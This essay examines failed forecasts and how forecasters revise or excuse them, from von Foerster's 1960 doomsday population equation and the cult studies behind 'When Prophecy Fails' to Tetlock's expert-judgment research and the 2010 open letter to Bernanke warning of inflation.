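As *t* approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but on a hyperbola each takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the second takes 50 and the third 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

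Von Foerster argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, cooperate against nature, so a larger population can grow faster. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, prefer the economist Michael Kremer's account, in which more people means more inventors, whose inventions let the land support more people. On this account, a population ten times larger grows ten times faster in percentage terms, and so adds a hundred times as many people a year.

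| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

World population stayed above the formula's predictions for three decades, though demographers had expected the formula to fail much sooner. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts part of a report from *Science*, quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who predicted in 1962 that the formula would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". As late as 1987, Umpleby, a systems scientist who has collected the papers in the debate, published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

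Researchers disagree about when the formula began to fail. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, while Korotayev and Malkov say it began within a few years of the formula's publication. The dates differ mainly because total population can stay close to a forecast long after its growth rate has diverged. The formula required growth to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth passed 2% in the 1960s and then slowed, to about 1.7% by 1990. Because the real population started above the formula's figure, the formula did not overtake it until the 1990s, and anyone who checked only the totals missed the change in growth for about twenty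 years.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose" to have fewer. People kept inventing, but families used the gains to live better instead of raising more children, which broke the link between invention and population growth that Kremer's account depends on.

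The original curve's close fit to past data did not make its forecast reliable. Korotayev and Malkov fitted similar curves to data up to 1973. One explained over 99.9% of the variation in world population but reached infinity in 2014 instead of 2026. Another fitted the size of the world economy nearly as well and reached infinity on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

Even a revised version of the forecast already looks too low. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds that population followed a hyperbola from 1700 to 2000 that would reach infinity in 2030. He modifies the curve to fit the years since, so that it peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The population is already around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Part of the gap may come from Yakovenko's use of World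 Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

Von Foerster probably never expected the formula to hold. The day was a joke, since 13 November was his birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The paper's subtitle said population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", a condition that was bound to fail because no population can reach infinity. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he wanted to show extrapolation was hopeless and to get people to act on population growth. Yet according to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he defended the article in *Science* without ever admitting the joke, and then never wrote about demography again. His papers show that when *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote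 a withering reply, then had to revise it in a hurry after learning that the letter was a joke.

The paper did make two serious claims about the future. The first was that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, which has so far been much more accurate than the forecast of famine Ehrlich made eight years later. The second was that holding the population steady would be "extraordinarily difficult", because it meant cutting the average family to just over two children. The world may already have gone further than that. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that people are now probably having too few children to replace themselves.

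## Do religious groups double down when the end does not come?

The usual psychological explanation for a defence as long as Ehrlich's comes from a study of a flying saucer group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that disproof can make committed believers more fervent. A man who has given up his job for a prediction finds its failure painful, because the evidence clashes with what he has believed and done. Festinger named this discomfort cognitive dissonance. The man could end it by dropping the belief, but then his sacrifices would have been for nothing. Festinger and his colleagues predicted that he would instead explain the failure away and recruit harder, since a belief seems more plausible when more people share it.

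They expected this only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) list in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. Believers must be deeply convinced, have done things that are hard to undo, and have fellow believers to support them. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must undeniably have failed.

### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by moving her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her main followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. The university dismissed him that December for promoting Martin's teachings. The three psychologists learned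 of the prophecy from a Chicago newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

On the night of 20 December, Martin's followers removed all the metal from their clothes and waited at her house for a flying saucer, which never came. Early the next morning, Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been refusing most interviews now rang the newspapers themselves. Festinger and his colleagues took this as the burst of recruiting they had predicted. They reported that most of the group kept believing until legal trouble scattered it.

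Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, disputes almost all of this. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he uses a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers to show that the group was recruiting months before the flood was due. From April 1954, Martin's messages told her to spread the news. In August, Laughead sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and ran a sequel in October, although the psychologists wrote that apparently no one on Laughead's list had printed it. Laughead also announced a book of Martin's teachings.

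Some of Kelly's other evidence is weaker. Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December, and the next day Martin was handing callers over to "lieutenants". But the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so the psychologists could count both as responses to a disappointment. Kelly replies that they moved the starting point to suit their theory. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The book treats this as part of a quiet period, yet it uses Martin's hour and a half with an air force sergeant on the 18th as an example of energetic recruiting. Riecken himself attributed the recruiting to newspaper publicity in his note, which is a simpler explanation than dissonance.

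### Brother Henry

According to the psychologists' own notes, Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son, and he encouraged the group to think him spiritually important. Yet the psychologists presented themselves as observers who had influenced the group as little as they could.

When the saucers failed to arrive, Martin produced a first message to explain why. Riecken mocked it and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge," and added that he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory. He then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing the message about the cancelled flood.

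The other observers also strengthened the group's beliefs. Liz Williams introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin cited her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When Laughead's sister asked the authorities to check on his children, Williams told the psychologist who came to the house that she was a covert researcher and that the investigation should stop. University officials who knew of the study had the investigation dropped. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

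This interference ruins the study as a test of the theory. If a researcher the group revered helped produce the message that sustained their belief, nobody can know what the believers would have done without him. Laughead's speech still vividly describes how sacrifices can trap someone in a belief, but he gave it to a friend who had begged for reassurance.

### Where Kelly overstates the case

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that Martin recanted. His evidence for the recantation is a 1955 magazine interview in which she said she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested in the same article that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Both were redefining the forecast rather than admitting a mistake, much as some peak oil writers did when they said they had only meant conventional crude.

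The evidence is stronger that Martin dropped the prophecy later. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they eventually compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prediction in those volumes, and no mention of the message that explained its failure. But he also reports that after Christmas she still insisted that aliens had hidden among the onlookers on Christmas Eve. She seems to have lost her belief in the prophecy over weeks or months, without clearly admitting that she had been wrong.

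It is also unclear why the group broke up. Festinger and his colleagues blamed outside pressure, while Kelly blames the failed prophecy. In the same two weeks that the prophecy failed, the police threatened to raid Martin's house, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter because relatives had accused her father of insanity. Because the two causes overlapped, we can't tell from this case alone which one broke up the group.

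Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Martin and the Laugheads did go on to study alien messages in Latin America. Kelly answers that they had believed in such messages before the prophecy, so only continued belief in the flood and its cancellation would support Festinger. That is the right standard for testing the theory. But Martin never doubted her source, even though she stopped naming dates, so Gulyas's point still matters to anyone hoping that a missed prediction will make people more careful in general.

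Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, have also defended the wider theory, in reply to a 2025 *New Yorker* article that raised similar doubts. They point out that the theory never predicted that belief always intensifies after disproof, or that it lasts forever, and that many other experiments support the theory. They are right that cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on one group in Oak Park, but the specific claim that disproof increases recruiting needs other evidence, which researchers have looked for in several other groups.

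### Other groups that waited

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden made the first attempt to repeat the finding in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal church whose members had read their prophet's sayings as a warning of imminent nuclear war and built fallout shelters. On 4 July, 135 people went underground. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 103 of them stayed for the full 42 days. When they came out, the prophet asked, "Did you have victory?", and they shouted that they had.

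The group's members made no attempt to win converts, although reporters were watching and would have given them an audience. According to *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985), they reread the prophecies and decided that none had predicted an immediate attack. They concluded that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. Kelly cites the study as evidence against both lasting conviction and recruiting, but on Melton's account it is evidence only against recruiting. Members said their faith had grown stronger, though they said so in church, in front of their leader, within hours of leaving the shelters.

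Jehovah's Witnesses have faced repeated failed predictions, and *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010) discusses the movement's key dates of 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review found that the Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg found the same among Dutch Witnesses after 1975. *How Prophecy Succeeds* argues that the Witnesses changed their dates mainly because their understanding of biblical chronology changed, not because predictions failed. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a missed date is an obvious reason to recheck a chronology. The theory predicts that recruitment should rise after a failed prediction, but the Witnesses recruited less and the movement still survived.

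### Fifteen years of dates

The longest study followed the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a breakaway sect in Missoula, Montana. Between 1980 and 1995, its founder, Leland Jensen, and his deputy, Neal Chase, set twenty dates for Armageddon or for smaller disasters leading up to it.

Jensen's first prediction was that on 29 April 1980 nuclear war would kill a third of humanity within an hour. Balch and colleagues judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, and Balch and two students spent the night in its shelters. At the next meeting Jensen told his followers to "teach as you never have before" and set out a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. The sect had recruited energetically before the date, but it stopped completely afterward, and attendance fell. Nobody left for six months, and those who did leave usually gave reasons other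 than the failed prediction, but the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded.

Jensen predicted that in 1986 Halley's comet would go into orbit around the earth and break up. This time hardly anyone prepared, and members had excuses ready. They said that perhaps God was using the comet to distract people from asteroids, or perhaps Jensen was "only a man". At a potluck dinner the night before, nobody mentioned the comet.

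By the 1990s Chase was making all the predictions, most of them about a nuclear bomb in New York. He predicted one for 29 November 1992. When terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with conventional explosives three months later, he found a verse in Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", counted a season as three months, and claimed to have been right to the second. After several more failed predictions, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

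Balch and his colleagues conclude that Festinger's theory describes the leaders fairly well but not the followers. After each failure, Jensen and Chase sent out press releases and urged everyone to recruit, while ordinary members went to work the next morning. By the 1990s these members had resumed recruiting, but they seldom mentioned the dates. One staunch supporter of Jensen told prospective members not to take Chase's predictions seriously. The sect put its energy into a twelve-person council, meant as the foundation of a future world government, which passed laws and argued over procedure. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still cared much about the dates, and he said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000.

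The group's members had quietly stopped acting as though its forecasts were true, although its press releases sounded as apocalyptic as ever. One former council officer thought most members would have been shocked if a forecast had come true.

### Do most groups survive?

By 1985 Melton had proposed discarding the idea that failed predictions increase recruiting. He thought Martin's calls to the press continued the group's earlier efforts to get publicity. But he agreed that religious groups usually survive a failed prediction. He argued that outsiders see a group organised around a prediction, whereas members belong to a community with many other beliefs and rituals. After a failure they comfort each other and then decide that the event did happen, but on a spiritual level where nobody can check it.

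His best example is the Millerites, perhaps 50,000 Americans who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. William Miller, who had worked out the chronology, admitted his error, but most of his followers would not. One of them, Hiram Edson, soon concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven that day, instead of coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this reinterpretation. It now has over 16 million members and refuses to set dates for Christ's return.

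Lorne Dawson reviewed more cases in 1999 and agreed that many groups survive. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that both men fell for survivorship bias by judging from groups that lasted long enough to be studied. A surviving church has archives and members to interview, while one that collapsed within a month may leave nothing behind. This can greatly inflate the apparent survival rate. If 100 groups predict the end of the world and only the 30 that survive leave records, every group a researcher can study will have survived.

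| Outcome | Groups | Share that scholars find | Groups studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Collapsed | 70 | 10% | 7 |

A scholar who counted the published cases would find that 18 of 25 groups (72%) had survived, when the true figure was 30%.

Kelly also says the published cases don't support the claim even at face value. Both reviews counted Martin's group as a survivor. Of the five cases he finds in Melton's article, two groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and another's fate can't be verified. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although his own source said it was defunct. In Kelly's count, the most common outcome is that the group ends.

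Part of this dispute is about what counts as survival. Melton noted that Martin was still a significant figure among people who claimed contact with aliens, while Kelly noted that none of her 1954 followers seem to have stayed with her. *When Prophecy Fails* said that the Millerites had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, which is defensible if one doesn't count the churches that descended from them.

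Even if a large share of groups dissolved after a failed prophecy, that would not show that the failure was the cause, because small groups often dissolve anyway. Kelly quotes the historian Greg Eghigian, who observed that some local flying saucer clubs of the period lasted only a few months. To measure the damage from a failed prediction, someone would have to compare groups that made one with similar groups that made no prediction, and neither side has done that.

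Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by choosing a group before its date arrives. They did this with Martin's group, which dissolved within weeks, and with the Montana sect, which was still meeting sixteen years later. Kelly plausibly suggests that such differences depend on where the prophecy comes from. He finds that groups do better when they take their prophecies from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when they rely on one person's revelations. Believers can decide that a prophet misread the Bible and still trust the Bible. When a message from Martin's aliens proved wrong, it cast doubt on her only source.

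### Five dollars now or five hundred later

All these studies rely on what believers said or did in front of each other, and people may profess more certainty than they feel. In May 2011, four economists found a way to check whether believers meant what they said. Harold Camping, the president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, had calculated that on 21 May God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of torment, before destroying the world in October. He had suggested September 1994 in an earlier book, without claiming to be sure. After that date passed, he became more confident, and said there was "no longer any question" about the new one.

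*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment the economists ran outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on the two Sundays before the predicted Saturday. Each volunteer saw amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the amounts at random. A volunteer who had circled that amount got a cheque for it, payable in four weeks, and anyone else got $5 immediately. Volunteers could not influence the draw, so their best strategy was to answer honestly.

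For comparison, they made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect the end of the world, so they resembled Camping's followers in most ways, but they did not share his predicted date.

The 29 Adventists behaved like people in ordinary experiments on patience. Half of them would wait four weeks for $7 or less instead of taking $5 immediately. Of the 23 Family Radio members, 22 preferred the immediate $5 to any later sum, including $500. The other member would wait for $200.

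We can estimate from these choices how sure Camping's followers were. The typical Adventist treated $7 in four weeks as worth $5 now, so $500 in four weeks should be worth about $357 now to someone sure of being able to spend it. A person who still prefers $5 now must think the chance of spending the $500 is below 5/357, or 1.4%. Camping's followers therefore acted as if they were at least 98.6% sure they would not be able to spend it. When the researchers raised the chance that the choice would count from 6% to 50%, which made it costlier to be wrong, the answers barely changed.

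The sample was small and came from people who attended Camping's own classes. About half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. A follower with slight doubts might have refused to circle anything because he feared he would lose his salvation by hedging. But the choices were private and involved real money, so they are much better evidence of sincerity than survey answers. They count against the idea that such people only pretend to believe to fit in.

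The followers were sincere, but they did not accept that the prediction had failed. Two hours after the predicted moment, the moderator of an online forum posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping had got the time wrong and that the saved would be taken up to heaven at midnight in Jerusalem. When that time passed, someone suggested adjusting for daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new times until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place, the same kind of reinterpretation Melton had described.

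### What carries over to secular forecasters

Religious groups have responded to failed predictions in very different ways, so critics' descriptions of peak oil as a quasi-religion and AI risk as millenarian are little help in predicting how those communities will respond. Each group's specific beliefs and organisation are more informative.

Camping's followers were certain of the date, so when it passed they could only drop the belief or reinterpret it. A forecaster who gave the same event a 50% chance can lower the figure and carry on without humiliation. Secular forecasters also work with evidence that outsiders can examine. Michael Lynch could test the peak oil forecasters' methods against British production figures, but nobody could check Martin's messages, and the newcomers whose stories she took as confirmation were researchers who had invented them. Secular communities lose some of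 this advantage when followers trust a favourite writer instead of checking the evidence, as many readers of the peak oil blogs did.

The split between leaders and followers probably carries over to forecasters. Chase's standing in the sect depended on his predictions, and he defended them long after most members had lost interest. A forecaster whose income or reputation depends on one forecast is in a similar position, so his public statements may be a poor guide to what the rest of his community believes. Members' actions are a better guide. The sect's abandoned shelters were better evidence of what its members believed than its press releases, and the food that peak oil believers stored showed that they were sincere. But Camping's followers passed the strictest test of sincerity in any of these studies and were wrong, so a forecaster's willingness to bet or make sacrifices is no evidence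 by itself that the forecast is good.

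## How can an honest revision be told from an excuse?

Camping's followers seem to have been sincere, and the recessions that Ehrlich and the peak oil writers blamed were real, so we can't judge whether a changed forecast is an improvement by the forecaster's sincerity or the truth of his excuse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock learned more by collecting thousands of forecasts, which let him see when experts used such arguments and when they didn't.

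### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. They made about 28,000 predictions, all anonymously (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). The project ran for almost 20 years, and its participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). On a typical question, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election, so seven points meant a 70% chance.

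The average expert did only slightly better than giving all three outcomes the same chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The experts were also overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

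These results understate the experts' skill a little. Collins reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that hard questions with only three sensible answers favor random guessing. Berkeley undergraduates who answered some of the same questions did far worse than the experts.

The experts' style of thinking explained which of them did better, while their experience and political views did not. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and qualify their predictions. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, while the hedgehogs lost to both.

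Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds when an outcome surprised them. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives a government a 90% chance of falling, while a rival theory gives it 30%. If the government survives, the expert's confidence should drop to 36% under Bayes' rule. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%, so in this example a typical fox would end up at 54% and a typical hedgehog at 72%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

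Readiness to change one's mind also has dangers. In one exercise, Tetlock described many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or didn't break up, and asked forecasters for the probability of each. Their answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes, because foxes could see how almost any story might happen. After the foxes scaled their figures back to 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

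### Seven defences

Experts whose predictions failed usually had an argument ready. Tetlock sorted these belief-system defences into seven types, and each of them is sometimes correct.

One defence of a failed forecast is that its conditions were never met. Some economists had expected rapid market reform to revive Russia. When its economy shrank in the 1990s, they said the government had never properly carried out the reforms. This is a fair defence if outsiders can check the condition separately from the result. If the only evidence of half-hearted reform is the shrinking economy, the argument is circular.

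Forecasters also blame outside shocks, as Ehrlich did. Wars and pandemics do upset good forecasts. But someone who gave a prediction a 95% chance was already claiming that no likely shock would stop it from coming true.

How far bad luck can excuse a miss depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance, while a model from Princeton gave Hillary Clinton about 99%. Both favoured the loser, but bad luck is a more plausible explanation for FiveThirtyEight's miss than for Princeton's.

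Other experts say they were almost right. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum with 49.4% of the vote, so anyone who predicted a win can fairly say it was close. A result that close suggests that giving them a 50% chance of winning was reasonable and 90% was too high.

*Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock's (2005) book on the study, describes two more defences, both made after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In one, when troops found no weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the war said that only the timing was off and that people should be patient. That was sensible in the first weeks, when searchers had seen little of the country, but it became less so with every site they ruled out.

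Other supporters admitted overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said it was the safer mistake. People have good reason to prepare for unlikely dangers, and homeowners don't regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. But a good reason to prepare doesn't excuse an inflated forecast, since homeowners can buy insurance without claiming that a fire is 90% likely. Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for forecasters who preferred to err on one side, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

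Finally, an expert can say that prediction is impossible. After the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised governments around the world, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee, "We are not clairvoyant." He had a point, because his analysts had often described the pressures in Tunisia and Egypt, and nobody could have known that one fruit seller's protest would set off the uprisings. The same claim is less convincing from people who were confident beforehand. Collins notes that in Tetlock's study, forecasters who began by thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about it by the end.

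### Excusing only the misses

Every defence is sometimes true, so a single use of one is little evidence of bias. Tetlock inferred bias from how unevenly experts used them. Many said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but according to Collins almost none made the same allowance for a rival. Tetlock also found that experts whose forecasts had failed were more inclined to accept these defences than experts whose forecasts had come true.

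If luck explained forecasters' misses, it would have produced some of their successes too. Suppose an expert makes 100 forecasts and gets 60 right, and accidents decide 20 of the outcomes, half in his favour and half against. Leaving out all 20 gives a fair record of 50 out of 80, or 63%. If he instead blames accidents for 20 of his misses and leaves out only those, he can claim 60 out of 80, or 75%.

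The experts were anonymous in the study, so their public reputations weren't at stake, and they were probably convincing themselves. Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, calls such debates an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", an old phrase for a situation in which people learn nothing no matter what happens.

### Progressive and degenerating revisions

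Counting excuses requires a long record, and most people who forecast a catastrophe have made only one big prediction. In a 1970 essay, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a single revision. Scientists seldom drop a theory because one prediction fails, he observed. They keep its central claims and change a lesser assumption, and he thought they were often right to. He called such a change progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failed prediction.

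Astronomy has a good example of each. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of his prediction. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet, closer to the sun than Mercury, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades but never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

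Both revisions looked equally sensible when Le Verrier made them. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend pressed the usual objection to his view, that we can tell a progressive revision from a degenerating one only in hindsight, and nobody can say how long to wait. The wait can be very long. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's, and for decades his supporters blamed impure samples. That explanation looked like a feeble excuse until the twentieth century, when physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

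Lakatos accepted much of this. He allowed that a person may rationally stick with a degenerating theory, but not deny its poor record.

The objection is less damaging for forecasts than for theories of matter, because a forecaster can set a deadline. With each of his two revisions, Le Verrier told astronomers where to look. Readers can likewise check, on the day a revised forecast appears, whether it specifies what to look for, even though they can't yet know whether it will succeed. Gardner and Tetlock go further and suggest that both sides in a policy debate agree beforehand what evidence would settle it and when each would say "I was wrong". A single forecaster can do the same with a revision condition, which is an observation, named in advance, that would make the forecaster change the forecast by a stated amount.

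### The letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010 the US Federal Reserve announced that it would buy $600 billion of government bonds to lower interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. Twenty-three economists, investors and writers objected in a public letter to its chairman, Ben Bernanke. Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke* warned that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and could distort financial markets. The signatories also said they did not think the purchases would promote employment.

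Inflation stayed low. The official twelve-month rate reached 3.9% in September 2011, then fell below 2% the next year. Consumer prices rose by an average of about 1.9% a year over the four years after the letter, and slightly less over the whole decade. Between the letter and the autumn of 2014, the dollar gained value against other major currencies and unemployment fell from 9.8% to 6.1%.

That October, reporters interviewed nine of the signatories for Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014). All nine stood by the letter, and between them they used several of Tetlock's defences.

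Geoffrey Wood, an economist in London, said that "everything has panned out" but that economists should be more cautious about timing. Amity Shlaes, who chaired a foundation, said inflation could still come and offered the safer-mistake defence that "you always want to be careful". The historian Niall Ferguson referred the reporters to an earlier post where he had told readers to note the word "risk" and the lack of a date. Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* reports that the fund manager Cliff Asness also argued that the letter had only warned of a risk.

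The letter did say "risk", and if the signatories had privately put that risk at 10%, four years without the predicted outcome would hardly count against them. But they never gave a figure, so nobody can tell whether they were unlucky, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Their statement about employment didn't use the word "risk", so they can't defend it the same way.

Jim Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street, not "at the checkout counter". This redefines the forecast. The letter had listed distorted financial markets as a separate danger, so Grant was counting the rise in share prices twice, as a distortion and as the missing inflation.

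John Taylor, a Stanford economist, had a better argument about jobs. He said this was America's slowest recovery ever and asked for evidence that the purchases had worked. But the slow recovery and falling unemployment are both consistent with either his view that the purchases did nothing or the view that they helped an economy that would otherwise have done worse.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, was the most candid. "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date," he said. He then predicted that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would go above 2%, but he didn't say when. More than seven years after the letter, a hostile critic writing for Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, knew of no signatory who had apologised or reconsidered.

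### Did the inflation of 2021–22 prove them right?

American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, the highest rate in about forty years. The Federal Reserve had been buying bonds again, on a much larger scale, and had roughly doubled its holdings during the pandemic.

This doesn't vindicate the 2010 warning, which was about a particular $600 billion of purchases. The purchases ended in June 2011, a decade before prices rose sharply. In the meantime there had been a pandemic, trillions of dollars of emergency government spending, worldwide shortages of goods and a war that raised energy prices. An undated warning of inflation is also almost certain to come true, because the United States has never gone twenty years without a spell of inflation above 5% since 1950.

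Holtz-Eakin's prediction came true much sooner, since core consumer price inflation passed 2% by the end of 2015. He deserves little credit for that, because 2% is roughly the rate the Federal Reserve aims for.

Wood has the best claim to vindication. He told Bloomberg that the economy was growing and that inflation could arrive if the Federal Reserve didn't slow the growth of money. The Fed stopped adding to its bond holdings that month and began raising interest rates the following year, so arguably his condition wasn't met and his warning no longer applied. In 2021 the Fed kept buying bonds while the economy boomed, and inflation arrived. This somewhat supports Wood's view of what causes inflation, though "could" makes his prediction weak and the inflation also had other strong causes.

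Richard Bove, a bank analyst, came close to a progressive revision. He argued that most of the money from the purchases had never reached the economy. This implies that similar purchases should raise prices when the money does reach households, as it did in 2020 and 2021, when the government borrowed heavily and sent people cheques. If he had said so in 2014, his prediction would have been new, risky and correct. Instead he used the point to question whether the purchases had done any good. A signatory who predicted high inflation in early 2021, with the new spending in view, deserves credit for that forecast, but it doesn't make the earlier one right.

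### A test with four questions

Tetlock's findings and Lakatos's distinction suggest four questions to ask about any revised forecast. A revision that does badly on these questions may still turn out true, as Prout's did, but other people don't yet have much reason to believe it.

1. Did the forecaster restate the old forecast in full? People misremember their predictions, and usually in their own favour. The restatement should include the date, the probability and any claims that have become embarrassing. In Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right*, a later defence of the Bernanke letter, the first passage quoted is about tax, spending and regulation, and comes after the letter's warning of inflation.

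2. Did a rule determine the size of the change? Bayes' rule is one, and a revision condition is another. Had the letter given a probability and a deadline, readers could have worked out how much credibility its signatories should lose after four years of low inflation. Without such figures, the signatories could decide after the event how much to concede, and most conceded nothing.

3. Does the new version risk being wrong soon? It should name something that will happen, or won't, within a year or two, and that people who reject the theory don't already expect. Holtz-Eakin's "I don't know when, but they will" fails on the date, and his 2% fails because almost everyone expected it.

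4. Did the forecaster examine convenient errors as hard as inconvenient ones? A forecaster who looks for flaws in the data only when they disagree with him will drift towards his own theory even if every flaw he finds is real. Bove complained in 2014 that the consumer price index leaves out house prices, which is true, because it measures housing costs through rents. Anyone who dismissed the index for that reason when it showed low inflation should have been just as suspicious of it in 2022, when it showed 9%.

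## Which forecasting communities stayed accurate, and what did they do differently?

Ehrlich and the signatories of the Bernanke letter judged their own predictions. Climate modellers, seismologists, weather forecasters and forecasting tournament entrants have less freedom to do that, because they publish numbers that other people can check against what happens. Most of them have better records than the famine and peak oil forecasters, though some also work on easier problems.

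### Climate models

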